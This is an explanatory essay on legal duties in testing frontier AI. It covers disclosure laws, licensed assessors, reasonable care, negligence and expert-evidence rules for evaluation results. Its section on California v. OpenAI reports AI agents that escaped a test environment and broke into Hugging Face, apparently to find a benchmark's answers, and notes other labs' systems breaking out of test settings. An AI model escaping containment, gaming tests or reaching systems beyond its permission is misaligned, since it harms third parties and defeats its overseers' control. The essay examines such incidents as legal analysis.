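A threshold that depends on the models a company expects to develop lets the company act before the danger arrives, but it is harder to enforce. The state would have to prove what the company expected and when, mostly from internal forecasts. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of its filing that it had not always noticed significant accelerations promptly. An honest failure to notice an acceleration would be a good defence if the duty began only when the company expected to cross the threshold.

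It may also matter that the clearest admission came in a filing for investors. US securities law can make a company liable for material misstatements in such a filing without proof of fault, and the damages can far exceed SB 53's $1 million penalty. METR's review had come out only days earlier, so it's hard to tell whether the review or the risk of liability mattered more.

The public cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. When a developer redacts a document that SB 53 requires, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the original information for five years. METR takes no payment for its work, but it depends on companies for access. *Review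 of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the August report, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing in that review.

### Licensed assessors

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require outside review and extend it to whether the developer's framework is good enough. The bill's text, dated 22 July and under Representative Jay Obernolte's name, had not become law by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

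The bill starts with a published framework much like California's, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them at least once a year. This would answer ARI's complaint about companies that promise almost nothing, if those requirements covered the quality of tests as well as the list of topics.

Large developers would also need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their frameworks, as in Illinois. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed assessor. The assessor would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were adequate, and report at least every six months. In the invented case, the assessor, unlike an auditor, could find a promise to use simple prompts inadequate even if the developer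 had kept it.

To get a licence, an assessor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, submit its testing methods for approval and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. The assessor could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. Without these rules, a developer might look for a lenient assessor, since it chooses and hires its own. However, the bill would protect assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, even if they were careless.

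The assessor would apply a cost-benefit test, under which safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model should bring $20 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, because the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails at 3 percent, when the expected loss is $30 billion. If a cyber score of 12 suggested the lower probability and a score of 41 the higher one, the assessor would have to decide which test to rely on. Even at 3 percent, the developer could pass by raising its forecast of the benefits to $40 billion, so the assessor would need to check that figure as carefully as the test.

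The bill is less clear about what happens when an assessor finds a framework inadequate. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it had responded or planned to respond to the recommendations, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, give it access or file the required reports, but rejecting its advice is not a listed violation. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to specify when corrective action is mandatory, so much of the assessor's power would depend on rules that nobody has written yet. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

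In a dispute like the one over Anthropic's threshold, the assessor would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not redact the government's copy. The public would get a redacted version, though the Under Secretary could review whether the redactions went too far. The bill's rule on misleading statements by developers is narrower than SB 53's. It penalises such statements in particular documents, such as reports on new models, replies to an assessor's findings and registration statements, so it might not cover a claim in a voluntary risk report like Anthropic's.

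## Reasonable care, and SB 1047's move away from reasonable assurance

The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed assessor decide whether a developer's testing plans were good enough. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have left much of that decision to the courts, which would have asked whether the developer took reasonable care. This test comes from negligence law and applies to AI developers even without the bill. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

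### What changed in August 2024

SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Until August 2024, the bill required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then replaced the reasonable assurance requirement with a duty of reasonable care.

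| Subject | Before the August amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Following it must provide reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Following it must satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model |
| Testing | The protocol identifies tests and results sufficient to give that assurance | The protocol identifies a testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate the risk |
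| Ban on release | Applies if there is an unreasonable risk that the model could cause or enable critical harm | Applies if there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause or "materially enable" critical harm |
| Penalties | Available for violations that have harmed nobody | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| False statements about compliance | Could be perjury | No criminal liability under the bill |
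| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | No new division; a board within an existing state agency |

"Reasonable assurance" is an auditing term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. That standard would have required the developer to reach a conclusion about the model, while reasonable care concerns how the developer behaves. When the science is weak, a developer can take reasonable care and still be unable to give reasonable assurance. Suppose a developer runs every good test that exists, and experts still see a 1 in 10 chance that the model could carry out a catastrophic attack. The developer has been careful, but it can hardly give reasonable assurance, so under the bill's earlier text it would have had to wait for better tests or add safeguards.

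The amendment only partly removed this obstacle, because the final text of *SB 1047* kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A careful developer facing that 1 in 10 chance might therefore still have been unable to release its model.

In the invented case, the developer's test, which produced a score of 12 out of 100 with simple prompts, would probably have failed under either wording, because it gave little assurance about attackers with better tools and the developer could easily have improved it. But if the outside team had reached 41 with a technique invented after the release, the developer could say it had been careful with the methods it had. Under the earlier text, it would also have had to explain why it was confident that nobody would soon find such a technique.

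The final bill listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" when a court decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and evaluated the risks. SB 53 lets the state directly enforce only the second, how faithfully a developer follows its protocol.

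### Who wanted the change, and who disliked it

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published by SafeSecureAI, the campaign for the bill, attributes the amendments to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Anthropic was the most visible influence, and was named in the headline of TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. In a letter that July, Anthropic had asked legislators to drop most of the bill's pre-harm enforcement. It proposed that if a catastrophe happened, the quality of the developer's protocol should help decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

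Opponents had complained that nobody could give assurances about everything a general-purpose model might do. The change to reasonable care largely answered this. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* noted that reasonable care is the default standard in common law, and that developers would not have to "prove" anything or prevent every harm. But the change did not win over the bill's main opponents. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the edits "window dressing", and OpenAI still opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

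People who wanted a stronger law had more reason to worry about the limit on penalties. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) points out that a court could still have ordered a developer to fix a dangerous model before any harm occurred. But a developer that tested badly would have paid no penalty if no harm followed. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned in May 2024 about relying on liability after harm occurs, because a company cannot pay for harm that exceeds its resources. They would choose regulation over tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) if they could have only one.

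Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and could give the public a false sense of security. These objections had little to do with either "reasonable care" or "reasonable assurance".

### How courts find a breach

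In a negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. The jury usually decides whether there was a breach by comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, knowing what the defendant knew or should have known. A defendant can breach the duty despite good intentions, and a bad outcome alone does not prove a breach.

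The risk must also have been foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think AI developers will often struggle to deny that criminal misuse of their models was foreseeable, because many have publicly warned of it. But they add that courts apply foreseeability flexibly. Some have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, and states could differ over AI in the same way.

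Causation may be harder to prove than breach. Someone suing over a poor evaluation has to show that a better one would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have acted differently. In the invented case, the developer's own threshold helps the claimant. A score of 41 would have exceeded the limit of 30, so the developer could hardly argue that it would have released the model unchanged. Unfortunately, a developer with no threshold could more easily make that argument.

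### The Hand formula

Judges and scholars often explain reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In that case, a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and it sank with its cargo. Under Hand's formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < P × L. The precaution in *Carroll Towing* was having someone on board.

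Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the cost of a precaution should be weighed against how much it reduces the expected loss. Suppose extra testing of a model costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The expected loss falls from $10 million to $5 million. That $5 million reduction is more than the $2 million cost of the testing, so skipping it is negligent.

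The arithmetic is easy, but nobody can measure those probabilities well. With the same cost and the same possible harm, other plausible estimates give different answers:

| Chance of catastrophe without the extra testing | Chance with it | Expected saving | Is skipping it negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | $50 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $5 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 10,000 | $1 million | No |
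| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $500,000 | No |

A developer's clean record does little to show which row is right, because catastrophes this rare would probably not have happened yet under any of them. Each side in a lawsuit could hire a respectable expert to defend the row it preferred, subject to the court's rules on expert evidence.

The second probability is especially hard to estimate, because a test reduces the risk only if it finds the danger and the developer then acts on it. In the third row, the risk falls by only a tenth, perhaps because the test misses most dangers or because the company usually releases its models anyway. A company should not be able to defend skipping a test by saying it would have ignored the result, but the better claim against that company is about its decision to release the model.

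The formula is much more useful when a precaution is cheap. By AISI's figures, running 100 cyber tasks five times each with a large token budget would cost about $5,000 in computing. Against a possible loss of $10 billion, that is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by even 1 in 2 million. Experts who disagree enormously about the risk can therefore still agree that the developer should have run those tests. That agreement is a bigger problem for the developer in the invented case than any dispute over the exact probability.

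A developer would probably reply that the main loss from testing comes from delay. If an extra month of tests postponed $100 million in benefits, the tests would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by at least one percentage point to justify the delay. This argument is worth considering, but it is weaker if the developer could have run the tests in parallel or started them earlier.

The formula also shows why negligence law may not motivate a small company to test. If a developer can pay only $1 billion, its expected liability from a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is at most $1 million. Skipping the $2 million of testing would then be negligent, but the developer would expect to save money by doing so.

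Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, and most juries never hear of it. Juries are more likely to hear evidence of what other companies do.

### When the whole industry is careless

In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges along the New Jersey coast ran into a storm, and two of the barges sank. The tugs had no working radio receivers. Other captains had heard the weather forecasts and taken shelter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the tug owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Judge Hand held them liable anyway, because an entire industry may lag in adopting "new and available devices". A radio was cheap and would have warned the captains in time.

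Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides what care is reasonable. If every frontier developer tested its models only with simple prompts, a court could still find them all negligent. Fine-tuning looks much like the radio once published papers explain how to do it and it costs little. A technique that only one research group can get to work is not comparable, because Hand's reasoning covered only devices that were available.

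Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. So if most competitors fine-tune their models before cyber tests, a developer that doesn't will need a good reason.

Medicine is the main exception. Courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other competent doctors do, without asking whether the whole profession should do better. The case for treating AI developers the same way is weak. Evaluators have no licensing body or settled practices, and a custom among a handful of companies could simply reflect what suits them.

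### Statutes and technical standards in negligence cases

A negligence claim can be much easier to prove if the defendant broke a safety statute. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of injury. The defendant can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

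Suppose a developer covered by SB 53 promises in its framework to fine-tune every model before testing it, skips the fine-tuning, and releases a model that then attacks a hospital. The hospital could argue that the developer violated the statute and that the presumption applies. The developer would reply that SB 53 is meant to inform the public, not to protect particular victims. The hospital has the better argument here, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. Its argument would be weaker if the developer had only left a heading out of the published framework, because it is hard to see how that could injure anyone.

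Violating a statute generally hurts a defendant more than complying with it helps. Unless the legislature has provided otherwise, courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. So a developer that promised to test its model with only simple prompts, and did so, could comply with SB 53 and still be negligent. But negligence law can address such a weak framework only after someone has been hurt.

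Voluntary technical standards have a similarly lopsided effect. Ignoring a widely used safety standard is good evidence against a developer, but following it is only some evidence in the developer's favour and doesn't give immunity. The standard's content also matters. Following a general one such as ISO/IEC 42001 would not help a developer show that testing with simple prompts was enough.

The EU Code is not American law, but its provisions on elicitation might be more useful to an American claimant, especially against a developer that has signed the Code. A developer's internal policies can count against it in a similar way. Courts often admit them as evidence of what the company thought was prudent, but usually do not treat them as the legal standard, partly because that would give companies a reason to write undemanding policies.

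### California v. OpenAI

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm while assessing its abilities. The worm escapes from the test environment and damages machines around the world. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought the company could plausibly be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions.

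Something similar happened in July 2026, with AI agents instead of a worm. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym when agents escaped the supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions. The investigators believe the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions instead of solving the tasks.

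California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them with too little oversight, in an environment that was "flawed and exploitable". It says OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit.

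California says that OpenAI's tests themselves endangered other people, whereas the complaint in the invented case is that testing failed to bring out what a model could do. The two problems are connected. Evaluators often measure a model's full ability on a version with few safety restrictions, so better elicitation calls for stronger containment. Poor containment can also ruin the measurement, because if a model steals the answers, its score is poor evidence of how well it solves the tasks.

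The state makes two claims, neither for negligence. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring. So the company's promises matter under this older law too, whether or not SB 53 required the document that contained them.

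The second claim is for public nuisance, a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). This is close to the reasoning behind the Hand formula. OpenAI can say that dangerous-capability tests reveal threats before criminals find them, but that supports the value of testing in general, and the state objects to testing without proper containment. It is more relevant to compare the cost of better isolation and monitoring with the harm they would have prevented.

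California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged misconduct and remove the nuisance. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that this would force the company to use monitoring systems and secure test environments. The state also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each of the two named defendants. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, or $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. The court orders probably matter more than the penalties for a company of OpenAI's size.

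OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. It also told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The first point resembles the tug owners' argument about radios. It is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) confirms that Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems hacking into places they shouldn't have. But if the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* carries over, every laboratory with the problem may have been careless.

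A better defence would be to show that no available precaution could have contained the agents. That would be difficult because, NPR reports, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. But an incident on 20 September suggests that better monitoring may not be enough. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, an agent escaped during a training run after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The company detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

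By early December 2026, no court had ruled on either claim. A judgment could settle whether developers must contain and monitor a dangerous model while they test it, and whether the public value of a test excuses some of the risk it creates. It could also establish that a company's public descriptions of its testing are promises to consumers, which would give the state a way to challenge a company's statements that its evaluations are rigorous. It would help less in deciding whether a result of 12 out of 100 with simple prompts was an adequate measurement, unless the developer had advertised something better.

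Florida's complaint against OpenAI includes claims for negligence and gross negligence, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes the complaint's allegations that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for one week and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If the case goes to trial, a jury may have to decide whether a week was long enough.

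Four non-profit groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before California's, alleges that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems. If that is true, any test of reasonable care is hard to apply, because the only adequate precaution may be not to build the model, and courts seldom hold that an entire activity is negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, under which a developer would pay for the harm however carefully it had tested. They think that frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but that courts are reluctant to extend the list beyond examples such as storing explosives in populated areas.

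## Evaluation results as expert evidence in court

Few jurors could tell whether a week was long enough to test GPT-4o, or whether a score of 12 out of 100 means a model is harmless. Both sides would call experts to explain this, and in American courts the judge first decides which of them the jury may hear. EU courts generally admit evidence freely and then decide how much weight to give it.

### How federal judges screen experts

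For decades, most American courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), which excluded the results of an early lie detector and required a new scientific technique to have "general acceptance" in its field. The U.S. Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), a case in which two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug the mothers had taken during pregnancy. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and an unpublished reanalysis of existing data. The lower courts refused to consider this evidence because it did not meet the *Frye* test.

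The Supreme Court held that a judge must instead decide whether expert testimony is relevant and has a reliable foundation. It suggested considering whether the technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards controlling its use, and whether it is generally accepted. None of these five factors is decisive. The families still lost, because in 1995 the appeals court applied the new test and excluded their evidence again.

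The evidence must also "fit" the dispute. In the Court's example, the phases of the moon can help show whether a night was dark, but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night. Similarly, a multiple-choice biology exam may be good evidence of what a model knows but poor evidence of whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's screening role to engineers and other technical experts, so it matters little whether AI evaluation counts as a science yet. Judges can choose which of the five considerations suit the expert's field. The Court also required experts to show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in their field. An evaluator who always gives models tools in the laboratory would therefore struggle to defend an opinion based only on simple prompts.

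The current test is in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended on 1 December 2023. The party calling an expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the methods are reliable;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by Daniel Capra, the reporter of the committee that drafted the amendment, explains that many judges had been letting juries decide whether an expert had enough data and had applied the method properly. The committee also wanted judges to exclude opinions that go beyond what the expert's method can support. By that reasoning, an expert could testify that a model solved 12 of 100 tasks with simple prompts, but not that it "cannot help attackers".

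The party that calls an expert must show that the expert's method is reliable, even if the other side has to prove the case. For example, Florida must prove that OpenAI was negligent, but if OpenAI calls an expert to say that its evaluation showed GPT-4o was safe, OpenAI must show that the expert's method is reliable.

### California's tests

California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, did not adopt *Daubert*. Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), a case about voiceprint identification, a new scientific technique must be generally accepted in its field. The witness must also be qualified and have used the correct procedures. *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) covers expert opinion more broadly and requires judges to exclude opinions that are speculative or unsupported by the material they rely on. The opinion excluded in that case estimated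 a small dental implant company's lost profits by comparing it to the industry's leaders.

New York and Illinois also require general acceptance for new techniques, so all three states with frontier AI laws use some version of the older test. Florida follows *Daubert*.

The choice of court could therefore matter in the invented case. Suppose the outside team got its score of 41 with a fine-tuning technique published only a month earlier. A federal judge could admit the result if the team showed that the technique worked, while a California judge might first ask whether most evaluators accepted it. The team could reply that *Kelly* is mainly meant for techniques that laypeople might mistake for infallible science, and that jurors can follow a recording of a model breaking into a practice server. This argument is good when the evidence is a model's success, but much weaker when an expert concludes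 from failures that a model lacks an ability, because jurors would have to take that inference on trust.

### The five considerations and a dangerous-capability test

A claim that a model can solve 41 tasks with certain tools and fine-tuning is easy to test, because another team can repeat the work. The claim that a score below 30 means the model is not dangerous is harder to test. An expert could support or attack it with reruns under other conditions, such as AISI's cyber tests with larger token budgets, or with evidence of what similar models have done outside a test. The break-in at Hugging Face is such evidence about OpenAI's models.

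Scientists call a test reliable if its results are consistent and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The Supreme Court explained that by "reliability" it meant trustworthiness, which for scientific evidence depends on validity, so getting the same score when a test is repeated is not enough. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, points out that a benchmark can keep producing the same score while leaving out much of the ability it is meant to cover.

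As evidence of peer review, an expert could cite published benchmarks and research on elicitation. A developer's report on its own model often won't have been peer reviewed, though an outside assessment like METR's can serve some of the same purpose. The Court did not require publication, since good new work may not be published yet. Developers also have a legitimate reason to keep some material secret, such as test questions about biological weapons. In a lawsuit, they could show it to the other side's experts under a court order that keeps it confidential.

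The error rate is probably the hardest point for an expert on AI evaluations to address. The *Daubert* opinion used voice identification as an example, and researchers can measure how often that technique fails because they know who spoke in each recording. But nobody knows a model's full ability in the same way. The range of 7 to 20 percent around the developer's score of 12 percent accounts only for chance in the developer's choice of tasks, and does not measure how often tests like this one miss a danger.

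An expert could estimate an evaluation's error rate by collecting past evaluations that put a model below its danger threshold and counting how many a stronger test later overturned. If the stronger tests overturned 6 out of 40, the observed error rate would be 15 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 30 percent. The estimate would probably still be too low, because the stronger tests could also have missed something. An expert without such a record could at least report how much the score varied between runs and how much it rose when testers put in more effort.

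The EU has no harmonised standard for evaluating systemic-risk models, but an expert could use the Code's criteria for rigour, or a protocol that the developer wrote before the test, as the controlling standard. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed a fairly small set of reported cases in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* and found that it matters whether a standard applies to the defendant and the risk, whether it reflects what people knew at the time, and whether an expert with a reliable method presents it. An expert who cited the Code in an American court would therefore have to explain why a voluntary European document describes good practice for the test in question.

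Whether a method is generally accepted depends on how broadly the expert describes it. Evaluators widely accept that they should give a model realistic tasks and suitable tools, but they disagree about which tasks best stand in for a biological attack. A federal judge could let the jury hear experts on both sides of that disagreement.

A well-documented evaluation would have a good chance of being admitted in federal court if the expert's conclusions stayed narrow. The other side could then attack it through cross-examination, which the Supreme Court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) called a traditional way of dealing with "shaky but admissible evidence". Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that the decision would turn judges into "amateur scientists". Judges can appoint their own experts to help them. The Federal Judicial Center also distributes the National Academies'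 *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) to federal judges, and says the new edition adds guides on computer science and artificial intelligence.

### Material for cross-examination

The most useful source for a cross-examiner may be *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of how researchers build AI benchmarks. The review covers 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, selected from 46,114 articles at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts examined each article's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

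| What the review found | What a lawyer could ask the expert |
|---|---|
| 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | Could the difference between these two models be chance? |
| 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure | How do you know that these tasks predict a real attack? |
| Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition | What exactly do you mean by "dangerous"? |
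| Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks | How does your practice server differ from a company's network? |
| 12.3% took their tasks only from readily accessible datasets | Did you choose these 100 tasks because they matter, or because you already had them? |
| 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline | How many would a skilled hacker have solved? |

Suppose an expert testifies that a new model is safer than an old one because it solved 12 tasks and the old one solved 15. If the two results are independent samples of 100 tasks, the 95 percent margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 9 points, so the new model could easily be the more capable of the two. An expert who called it safer on this evidence would overstate the result, and under the amended Rule 702 the judge could exclude that opinion before the jury heard it.

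The review has limits as evidence against a particular evaluation. It covers benchmarks published at academic conferences, while developers create many dangerous-capability tests themselves. Its percentages show which weaknesses are common in the field, not whether the test in dispute has them. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that a missing statistical analysis does not mean that every reported difference is noise. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often. When two of them read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and an opposing lawyer would surely mention this.

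A second review, carried out under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and summarised in *EvalSafetyGap*, identified nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks. They include misaligned incentives and the risk that developers game the tests. A lawyer could cite these problems when asking who chose the tasks and whether that person's employer wanted to release the model.

### Proposed Rule 707

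Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it may not cover a computer's conclusion that a party offers without an expert to defend it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and does not know how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the same reliability requirements as an expert's opinion.

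The advisory committee published a first version in August 2025. Public comment was mixed, according to Furman, and most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee's revised draft of May 2026 covers "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, other proof would do, such as convincing validation tests showing a low error rate.

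The committee did not send this draft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. At a meeting on 15 October, invited experts struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from those of ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider project on AI rules.

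Even if the draft rule took effect, it would probably not cover most evaluation results, because a human evaluator would normally present them and Rule 702 would already apply. The draft would also cover only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A log of the commands a model typed while breaking into a server is a record of what happened, like security camera footage, rather than an opinion.

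Scoring is different because evaluators often use a second AI model to grade answers. Bean and colleagues found this practice in 17.1 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed. If a party offered the grading model's assessment that an answer would "help a novice make a pathogen" without expert testimony, Rule 707 could apply. If an expert relied on that assessment, the judge would examine the grading model under Rule 702.

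Some state courts have already dealt with AI output. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust case, a financial expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his calculations. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. The court found the expert's evidence unreliable and said that judges should hold a hearing on general acceptance before admitting AI-generated evidence. Copilot had in effect failed a small reproducibility test, though the case did not involve a test for dangerous abilities.

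### Evidence a jury may hear and testing that was lawful

A judge who admits an evaluation decides only that the jury may hear it. That ruling does not settle whether the developer tested carefully enough, and a developer can succeed on either question and fail on the other.

Suppose the hypothetical developer ran its 100-task evaluation correctly, kept full records, and found that the model solved about 12 tasks each time it repeated the evaluation. Its expert could probably tell the jury that the model solved 12 tasks with simple prompts, which is relevant to what an ordinary customer could do with it. The jury could believe this testimony and still find the developer negligent for never testing the model with tools.

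Conversely, a court may exclude evaluation evidence even though the developer was careful. A developer might do more than its competitors by using every established elicitation method and adding a new technique that looks for hidden abilities in the model's internal activity. Nobody has published the technique or measured how often it fails, so a judge could reasonably bar an expert from relying on it to testify that the model had no hidden abilities. But trying the technique was not careless, and the developer may have done everything the law required.

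This problem is worse in courts that require a method to be generally accepted, as California's do. The further a method goes beyond accepted practice, as the Code's "state of the art" does, the harder it may be to get its results admitted there. A developer that wants to release its model safely and defend itself later would benefit from running an established test alongside the new one.

The two decisions also depend on what was known at different times. The judge assesses a method's reliability by what experts know at the time of trial. The outside team's 41 could therefore be admissible even if the team invented its technique after the release, although the result would then not show that the developer had been careless.

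A weak test can also come before the jury for another purpose. Rule 702 may stop the developer from using its 12 as proof that the model is safe, but it does not stop the injured person from showing that this was the only test the developer ran. The jury needs this fact about the developer's conduct to decide whether the developer was careful.

A court can decide a case by excluding the plaintiff's evidence, without judging the developer's test. A hospital suing over a cyberattack has to prove that better testing would have revealed the danger. If it relies on the outside team's result of 41, and the judge finds that team's method unreliable and excludes the result, the hospital may have no evidence of causation left. The judge can then rule for the developer before trial, even if the developer's own test was very poor.

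## Drug law's "adequate and well-controlled investigations" as a model

American drug law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer before a drug goes on sale, whereas in a negligence case the burden is on the injured person. Section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *New drugs*, prohibits selling a new drug across state lines without an approved application. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse approval unless the manufacturer provides "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which the section defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. This wording is about as vague as "state of the art", but the FDA and the courts have made it precise enough to reject particular studies.

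### How the FDA gave the phrase its content

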